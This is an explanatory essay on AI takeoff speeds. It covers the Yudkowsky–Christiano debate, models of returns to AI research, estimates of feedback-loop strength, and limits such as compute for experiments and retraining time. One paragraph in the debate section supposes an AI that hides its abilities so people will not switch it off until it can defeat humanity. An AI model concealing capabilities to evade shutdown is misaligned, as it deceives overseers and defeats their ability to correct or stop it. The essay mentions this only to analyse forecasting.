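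The size of a jump also depends on the growth curve that researchers expect. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships were expected to grow linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead. Christiano expects AI to bring this kind of accelerating growth, so a very steep rise could fit his view. The warship curve also shows why extrapolating such growth calls for caution. It reached infinite size by the late 1860s, but it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

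Only two of the trends were about AI. Chess programs had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, was only a few years ahead of its trend, which covered two years. None of the ten events in the table involved a technology that could design its own successor. The study gives a reason to expect gradual progress in AI by default, but it has little bearing on whether self-improvement would be an exception.

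A jump may be a sign that faster progress will follow. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, went from rising by 0.41 degrees a year to rising by 5.7. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a leap ahead of trend in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

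### Smooth trends and sudden consequences

Yudkowsky accepts that powerful AI will have precursors, but he denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. Nobody built a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, and he knows of no earlier company that had most of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value.

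*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody knows beforehand which tripling will matter. Similarly, researchers can plot how well a real language model predicts text and get a fairly smooth line, but they can't tell from the line when the model will be able to do something new and important.

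Christiano replies that he is happy to predict gradual change in things people do care about, such as the jobs AI does or the money people pay for it. If Yudkowsky thinks these are the wrong measures, he should propose better ones. That is a fair challenge, because almost any history would fit Yudkowsky's view if he didn't name a measure. But it doesn't show that the abilities needed for a takeoff will appear in proportion to revenue.

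Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about whether investors will fund the right approach. Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers worked far from where most of the money for vehicles was going, and that a team of about 15 people built the Go program AlphaGo while other companies were spending billions on software. He argues that even if investors put a trillion dollars into AI, the decisive prototype could come from a neglected part of the field. Christiano replies that AlphaGo made such a large leap because a large laboratory had entered a field of individual programmers. He expects fewer such openings once an industry has spent trillions on research.

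### Would economic statistics show a takeoff?

Christiano thinks it very likely that world output will grow by 10% in a single year before any AI catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% until AI kills everyone. He argues that regulation and slow adoption, rather than a shortage of good ideas, now hold back most of the economy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would save little time if approval still took years. AI could also learn to drive cars well, and the world could end before regulators let people buy self-driving cars.

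Christiano lists things that AI could help people make more of, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and computers. Some countries may refuse to build them, but he thinks it unlikely that the whole world would. Adoption doesn't have to be broad, either. In his scenario, Google and its peers could grow to 10–20% of the American economy without most people changing how they work.

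An AI might also hide what it can do. Suppose its IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it would need 800 to defeat humanity. If it expects people to switch it off once they realize this, its best plan is to hide its ability for a year, until its IQ reaches 800. Its growth would then look disappointing just before the takeoff.

Price statistics could also obscure progress. If half of a $100 basket of goods became ten times cheaper, the basket would cost $55. If that half became 10,000 times cheaper, the basket would cost about $50. Measures of output that use a fixed basket would barely distinguish the two cases, even though the second technology is far more powerful.

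Ordinary economic growth is therefore weak evidence that no takeoff is happening. But Yudkowsky's argument about regulation applies much less to AI companies, which can use their own systems for research without waiting years for approval. If Christiano is right, the acceleration should be visible at these companies long before it appears in national economic statistics.

### What the two views predicted for 2020 to 2026

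In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found it surprisingly hard to find a near-term prediction they disagreed on. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, followed by slightly better ones. He guessed that annual income from Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, would quickly reach some level below $10 million and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two.

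Christiano also predicted that investment would rise rapidly, and described a later stage in which trillions of dollars go into AI and revenues are probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, but he could imagine exceptions in lightly regulated markets, including a hundred-billion-dollar industry in AI companions. Large AI revenues would therefore be some evidence for Christiano's view, but not conclusive evidence.

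Yudkowsky won his only formal bet with Christiano. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records that Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. According to *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems in 2025 and scored 35 points out of 42, with three former medallists as graders. This is evidence that Yudkowsky was better at anticipating fast progress in mathematics. But he thought the result only roughly twice as likely as Christiano did, so it should move someone who began with even odds between them to about two to one in Yudkowsky's favour. A gold medal is also weak evidence about whether AI will improve itself in days or in years.

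The use of AI in research is more relevant, and the evidence on it favours Christiano. In 2021 he considered Codex almost useless. Five years later, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This resembles the system Christiano had described, although he meant a doubling for the entire field and METR studied one company. Yudkowsky had said he would not be very surprised if a powerful prototype appeared before AI had automated large parts of AI research. That is still possible, but researchers already rely on AI a good deal, so such a prototype would now be less of a jump from what came before.

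Growth statistics don't yet favor either view. AI hasn't caused a year of 10% growth, as Yudkowsky expected, but Christiano can say it is too early for one. Yudkowsky agreed that such a year would look much more like Christiano's world than his own, unless it was just a recovery from a pandemic. Christiano also suggested a bet at 25% on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045.

The next doublings in research speed should be more informative. Christiano's account will look increasingly plausible if they arrive one after another over months or years, with several companies close together. Yudkowsky's will look better if one project suddenly does something no rival could come close to doing six months earlier, but he expects steady progress right up to that jump, so the evidence for his view could arrive too late for anyone to use.

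## How does the strength of the feedback loop set the pace?

Yudkowsky and Christiano both describe a series of doublings in which better software produces better AI, which then improves the software again. Whether the series takes months or decades depends largely on how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones modeled growth in which researchers use up the easy ideas first, so each further advance takes more work. People who study takeoff have adapted his equations to AI that does the research itself.

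### From research to doublings

Let S be the efficiency of a company's software, meaning how much AI work the company gets out of a given stock of chips. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into that software so far. In suitable units, the model is

S = R^r

where r is the *returns to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With r = 2, doubling all the research done so far makes the software four times as efficient. With r = 0.5, it takes four times as much research to double the efficiency once.

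Now suppose that AI does all the research, that the company gets no more chips, and that every improvement takes effect at once. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort per month rises in step with S:

dR/dt = kS

where k is a constant. For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. Dividing the work by the workforce gives the length of each doubling relative to the one before:

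2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Ten doublings make the software 1,024 times as efficient. The table shows how long they take, first in units of the first doubling's length and then assuming the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling relative to the last | Ten doublings, in first-doubling lengths | Ten doublings if the first takes 3 months | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
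| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 | 10 months | 4 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 19 months | 1 month |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 30 months | 3 months |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 53.5 | 13 years | 3.6 years |

At r = 1, the work needed for each doubling grows exactly as fast as the workforce, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. In theory, infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, which is 3.4 times the length of the first doubling at r = 2 and 9.2 times at r = 1.2. When r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows down even though AI is doing all the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against Good's claim that an explosion would be certain.

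The formula also shows how optimistic Yudkowsky's example of the engineers was. Each of their doublings took half as long as the last, and no finite value of r gives that pattern, because the second doubling would have to need no more research than the first.

Jones's equations can also account for researchers duplicating one another's efforts when they work at the same time. Suppose doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by only about 40%. If r already takes this into account, the dividing line stays at one, but each doubling is closer in length to the one before. Ten doublings at r = 2 then take 5.2 times as long as the first doubling, instead of 3.3 times.

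The value of r doesn't determine how long the first doubling takes, which matters just as much to anyone living through the takeoff. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that soon after AI can do all the research, a company could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers. The first doubling could then be very short. If it took a month and r were only 0.7, software would still become eight times as efficient in just over four months, before the slowdown became obvious. If the first doubling instead took two years and r were 1.2, all ten doublings would take more than 12 years.

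### What the estimates rest on

Nobody has yet seen fully automated AI research, so every estimate of r comes from research by people. The usual method is to find a period in which software efficiency and research effort both grew at fairly steady rates, and divide one rate by the other:

r = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

Eth and Davidson compared the rate of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in research effort, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They found that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above one. They concluded that the first systems able to fully automate AI research could produce far better ones within months, even without more computing power.

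Other researchers have applied similar methods to narrower sets of data. Davidson and Houlden used data on computer vision, while Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used data on computer chess. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) has estimates for both language models and vision. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects these figures and adds a new one, based mainly on the cost of running AI models. The last column below applies the doubling formula to each central estimate.

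| Source | Data | Estimate of r | Range | Ten doublings, in first-doubling lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 | 2.5–10 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 6.3 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.5 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 5.7 |
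| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8.2 |

Most central estimates are a little above one, but most ranges include one. This uncertainty matters because small differences in r around one lead to very different rates of progress. At r = 0.4, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range, ten doublings would together take about 18,000 times as long as the first. At the top of the range, they would take less than three times as long.

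The value of r is hard to estimate largely because software progress is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year, and they assume that research inputs triple each year, which gives an r of 1. But they also cite estimates that efficiency improves tenfold a year, or only 1.5-fold for small models. With the same growth in research inputs, these would give an r of 2.1 and 0.37.

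The figure for small models comes from work by Hans Gundlach and others, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain did not depend on training at larger and larger scale. If that is right, much of the apparent improvement in software might not have appeared with a fixed stock of chips, and the model assumes a fixed stock. As a possible defence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute, and might have found different methods if they had expected less.

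Research effort is hard to measure too. Companies report their total staff more often than their number of researchers. Researchers' supply of chips also grew along with their numbers, so if we count only people, we credit them with progress that may have needed the extra chips. How much this matters depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments, which *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines.

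### The loop as it stands in 2026

An r slightly above one would mean that the loop speeds up once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask a different question, which is whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do much of the work. Their condition is

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better software > 1

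Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. One of the terms, r, is the return to research. In the simple model the other two multiply to one, because doubling software efficiency doubles the research effort. If the research still depends partly on people, the product of those two terms could be much lower.

The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In past data, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling software efficiency does the same. With r at one, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, or roughly 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold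 if that upgrade had made its research about 15% more productive.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their speed-up from AI at about four times. That is 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points, or a little over half the rate the loop requires.

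Even 9% is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and people's work is only one input to research. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those were the true gains over the same 16 points, the loop would have to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), similarly estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger.

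The strength of the loop can also be estimated from spending instead of people's reports of their own productivity. Older data suggest that one extra ECI point is worth having about 15–30% more AI workers. How much this adds to total research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI workers. If the figure is 30%, that share would have to exceed half before the loop could sustain itself, and if it is 15%, even the entire budget would barely be enough. No company publishes this share, but it is probably rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

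Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, but is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the average over 16 points could be lower than the figure for the latest few. Their result is reasonable evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the whole period since early 2025, but much weaker evidence about 2027.

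They also expect AI to improve some parts of the software much faster than others, which could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose two processes each use half the compute for training a model, and AI cuts the compute for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency nearly doubles, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process. A similar limit could affect what AI learns to do. It might become very good at optimising code, where it can check its results, while it improves at most other work at the old rate. The feedback loop would then run at full strength without making AI clearly superhuman at every kind of work.

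Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows that this economic loop and the research loop reinforce each other, so growth could become explosive even if neither loop would be strong enough alone. But chips and factories take time to build, so a takeoff that needs the economic loop would probably be slower.

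### Do harder ideas rule out an acceleration?

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with research spending in November 2026. They found that progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last (reported in Smith 2026, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*). They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

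The standard model predicts this. With any finite r, each doubling needs more research than the one before, so ideas get harder to find whether r is 0.7 or 2. The pace depends on whether the difficulty rises faster than the supply of researchers.

Computer chips illustrate the difference. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling chip density every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen sharply. But the number of researchers doubled just over four times, while density doubled more than 20 times over roughly the same four decades, which gives an r of about five. If chips could have done all the research and manufacturing needed to make the next, denser ones, with no delay, progress would have accelerated even though each doubling was harder to achieve.

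Spending is also an awkward measure of effort. Research spending can rise because a company hires more people or because it pays the same people more. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index fits AI research, where the price of compute falls quickly while wages do not. If salaries have risen, measuring effort in dollars makes ideas look harder to find than they are.

The unit of progress creates a similar problem. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, the standard chess rating. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, so the same programs have improved exponentially on the underlying scale. If each Elo point took constant effort, each unit of strength would therefore take less and less. Garicano and Imas's result is a good reason to doubt that automated research would progress easily, but it doesn't by itself show that r is below one.

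### Why the curve need not go vertical

When r is above one, the simple model predicts infinitely efficient software by a fixed date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this prediction depends on assuming that improvements feed back without delay.

In reality, someone has to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, even one second, then only finitely many trips can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so the total can grow extremely fast but is always finite.

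The curve becomes vertical only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. If the nth generation took 12/n months instead (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the generation time would also approach zero, but too slowly. Ten generations would take about three years, a hundred just over five, and a thousand seven and a half. The total time would grow without limit, so infinitely many generations could not fit into any finite period.

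The size of each generation's gain hardly affects whether the curve becomes vertical. If infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, capability grows without limit in that time even if each generation adds only the same small amount. Otherwise, the curve never becomes vertical, however large the gain in each generation.

Ord doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily short. They range from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the instructions and tools around a model, to months for better training methods and decades for a new way of making chips. The quick loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops also keep producing them. Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient software could progressively shorten training runs. That could greatly reduce the generation time, but Ord expects it to reach a minimum.

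He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without heading for a vertical line. In the simple model these always go together. They come apart if, for example, capability A grows according to

dA/dt = A × log A

This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as their number grew. The solution is an exponential of an exponential, which eventually exceeds every ordinary exponential but is finite at every date. With continuous feedback, Ord finds that only a narrow set of equations behave like this. With a fixed generation time, this kind of growth occurs whenever the gain per generation increases more than proportionally with A.

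The distinction affects how people should read warning signs. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. If the monthly rate keeps rising by ten percentage points, the measure will never reach infinity in a finite time, though it would be natural to conclude from those three months that it will. Ord adds that nobody can tell from returns over a finite period whether a process would reach infinity in this way.

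None of this makes a hard takeoff impossible. In the example of rising monthly rates, capability would grow about 310-fold in the first year. In the worked example from the table, with r = 2, a first doubling of three months and no delay, software efficiency reaches 1,024 times its starting level in ten months and becomes infinite soon afterwards. A delay keeps efficiency finite, but the rise is still fast. Efficiency passes the same level in the 13th month if improvements take effect only once a month, and by month 18 if they do so every three months.

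A floor on the generation time would matter more if each generation brought a steady percentage gain. At 30% per generation, a one-month floor would allow 23-fold growth in a year, while a three-month floor would allow less than threefold growth. Ord thinks a plausible takeoff would begin at the pace of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the loop, grow exponentially at a much faster rate as the loop neared the floor, and finally level off. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. That seems sensible, since the length of the loop affects the pace whatever the true value of r.

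### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

In the simple model, better software is equivalent to more AI researchers. Ord observes that this describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. Tadepalli objects that weak researchers, however many, can't always replace a strong one. For example, the standard equations imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

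He therefore divides AI research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much useful work AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, which includes doing those tasks better. The tasks complement one another, so a shortage of work on one limits the value of the rest.

Suppose first that AI gets cheaper but doesn't learn any new tasks. The company soon has more AI labour than it can use, and the tasks that still need people limit its output. In Tadepalli's central case, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited free AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

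If AI learns new tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more work. If its chips can do as much research as its human staff, total output can at most double, however many tasks AI has mastered. Acceleration can therefore sustain itself only if both kinds of progress outpace the growing difficulty of research, and the slower kind sets the long-run pace.

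Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, and both have to exceed one. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year by the growth rate of research staff, 0.86, which gives the 1.07 in the earlier table. For capability, he uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for a task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing. It had doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After he removes the part of this progress that came from more training compute, the return is 3.45.

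Both central estimates pass, but the one for efficiency only barely. Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. An AI's continued progress on longer tasks is therefore not enough evidence of a coming acceleration unless the cost of running it at a given level of performance is also falling quickly.

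Efficiency is also what researchers know least about. The most relevant estimate is a 3.2-fold gain per year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. It is based on the prices of a small set of open models on one test of graduate-level science questions between April 2024 and November 2025. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

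The capability estimate is also open to doubt, because it uses 96 test tasks to represent all AI research and assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. If so, the share of research that only people can do is shrinking more slowly than the time horizon suggests.

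Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could make the loop weaker than he estimates. But he assumes that some tasks always remain for people, which could make the loop stronger than he estimates. He would count an AI with much better research judgement than any person only as a more efficient worker on tasks it could already do, although many forecasts of a fast takeoff rely on that kind of AI.

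## What could slow the loop down?

Compute for experiments is only one of the possible limits these models leave out. In January 2011, after a workshop on intelligence explosions, the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote their essay in reply, arguing that none was likely to be a serious obstacle. The last column of the table shows how the candidates look in 2026.

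| Candidate limit | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply | Relevance to present systems |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Human-level AI would attract money even in a stagnant economy | Low so far |
| Investment | Companies and governments would race to fund it | Low so far, but higher if costs keep multiplying |
| Gathering empirical information | More intelligence finds faster ways to experiment | High, mainly through compute for experiments |
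| Software complexity | AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | High, because improvements get harder to find |
| Hardware | A need for supercomputers would slow only the early stage | High |
| Bandwidth | AIs can work on separate parts of the research | Moderate, as part of the cost of coordinating many agents |
| Light-speed delay | Brain signals are so slow that electronics has plenty of room | Low |

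In 2011 they found the funding for general AI "noticeably weak" and correctly expected money to follow once the technology looked feasible. Cunningham and colleagues report that outside investors now pay for most of what AI companies spend. But spending can't multiply for long. If it started at 1% of a country's output and tripled every year, it would exceed the country's entire output in just over four years.

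Loosemore and Goertzel's reply on software is less convincing today, because AI companies already use the fastest chips they can get. An AI that needed better hardware would have to wait for someone to make it. Loosemore and Goertzel also assumed that an AI must understand its own design before an intelligence explosion can start. The futurist Peter Bishop questioned this in a response printed with the 2012 book version of their essay. He said people might build an AI without understanding how it thinks or how they themselves think. Developers now keep improving neural networks that they can't fully explain, which supports his point.

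One argument that experiments aren't yet the limit on progress is that companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but don't complain that nature is too slow. It would be odd if science had run out of researchers and reached the maximum speed of experiments at the same time. This is a reasonable argument about physical limits, but it doesn't work for inputs that a company buys, such as chips. A sensible company moves money between researchers and chips until an extra dollar brings the same progress from either, so we should expect both to be scarce at once.

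A limit can delay an acceleration, cap its speed or end it. Sandberg asked about speed, but the other two effects matter just as much for the length of a takeoff.

### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the work and does it s times faster, while the rest continues at the old pace. The whole job then runs

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the result is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. In a 40-hour project, the 32 hours that AI takes over shrink to 3.2, but the other eight remain. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would still take eight hours, so the speed-up can't exceed five.

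Making the AI 100 times faster instead of 10 would raise the total speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping it 10 times faster but raising its share of the work from 80% to 90% would raise the total to 5.3. Progress could therefore look disappointing while AI gets better at tasks it already does, then jump when it learns one of the tasks people still do.

The formula assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, but a company can often make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. This is why Tadepalli's model allows a sixfold gain when AI can do half the tasks, while the formula allows only a doubling.

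Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer's daily output of accepted code rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. Even if coding then took no time at all, they could do only twice as much of their other work. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could therefore at most double. So either the proportions are flexible or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

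If the proportions are flexible, a common assumption in economics is that 1% more code adds half a percent to a researcher's total output. Eight times as much code then makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The answer depends surprisingly little on how easily code can replace other work, provided researchers divide their time sensibly:

- If code is a fairly poor replacement (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), AI must have made coding 23 times faster, and researchers now spend only 17% of their time on it. Their output rises 2.7-fold.
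- If code is a good replacement (an elasticity of 2), coding is only 4.8 times faster, but it takes up 83% of their time. Their output rises 2.9-fold.

The value of the new code matters more. If AI writes 1.8 lines where a person would write one, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and researchers are 2.1 times as productive. If half of the remaining code is also nearly useless, they are 1.5 times as productive. These figures cover only researchers' labour. If compute contributes as much to progress as labour does and its supply doesn't change, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up progress by about 1.7 times, which is not far from METR's overall estimate for Anthropic.

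### Compute for experiments

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. If a company's chips are already busy with such trials, a thousand extra AI researchers may mostly lengthen the queue. How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, between labour and compute. This is the percentage change in a company's ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above one, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below one, the scarcer input limits total research output. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions.

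Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. Total research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.58. It almost doubles if σ is 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ is zero.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, at both 2.58 and roughly zero from the same data. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They first counted raw compute. It became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies responded by using far more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58.

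They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models. These models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

If σ is above one, whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, as in the simple model. If σ is below one, software progress on a fixed stock of chips could keep accelerating only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. If improvements did get easier to find, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

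Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which could badly distort the second estimate. Epoch's figures, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggest that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, with the rest going to experiments and other unreleased training. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same factor every year, but the results could change a lot if the true ratio changed over time.

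The first estimate rests on better data, but it assumes that raw compute is the right measure. If that were true, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it changed the answer completely. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below one, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way.

The history of AI research gives some reason to doubt a very tight bottleneck. In a discussion of Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a commenter argued that the ratio of labour to compute has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simplest model and concluded that σ in that model should be above about 0.83. At 0.83, if both inputs start out equally important, unlimited labour could raise research effort 32-fold on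 the same chips. He thought the argument was weaker if researchers need near-frontier experiments.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways around the shortage. More efficient software lets each experiment use less compute, and AI systems doing the research could remove bugs before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it once they have learned enough. They could also run smaller experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute.

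Small trials would help a great deal at first, but they might not keep an acceleration going. If a trial a thousandth the size of the leading model is good enough, a company can run 1,000 times as many. But as its models grow, the trials have to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu point out that this fixed advantage doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. To keep accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from trials that are smaller relative to the leading model.

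Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to account for fixed hardware. At 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency would take twice as long as the one before. A shortage of compute for experiments therefore limits the speed if σ is low, and could end the acceleration.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that controlled experiments are the best way to get better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues describe one design, in which a company gives its research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compares their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If either increase alone would achieve little but both together would achieve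 a lot, labour can't easily replace compute.

### The time it takes to train a new system

Training a leading AI system takes about three months, and a company can't use many of its new ideas until it has trained a new system. Davidson examines this delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress.

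In the simple model, software efficiency has to double r/(r − 1) times before the pace of progress doubles. Davidson's central guess is about five doublings, or an r of 1.25. To double the pace of the whole loop, the company must also halve its training time. This takes one extra doubling of efficiency, which lets the company train an equally capable system with half the compute in half the time. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, the company would need two.

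That calculation assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as progress sped up. Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before capability becomes infinite in the model, a point used only to mark the end of the acceleration. The first doubling takes about two to six weeks in these examples, and is shortest in the last row.

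| r | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | – | 10 months |
| 3 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles the length of the acceleration if the first training run takes 30 days, and triples it if that run takes 100 days. The delay is largest when automation comes as a surprise, so training time most slows the kind of takeoff that would give institutions the least warning.

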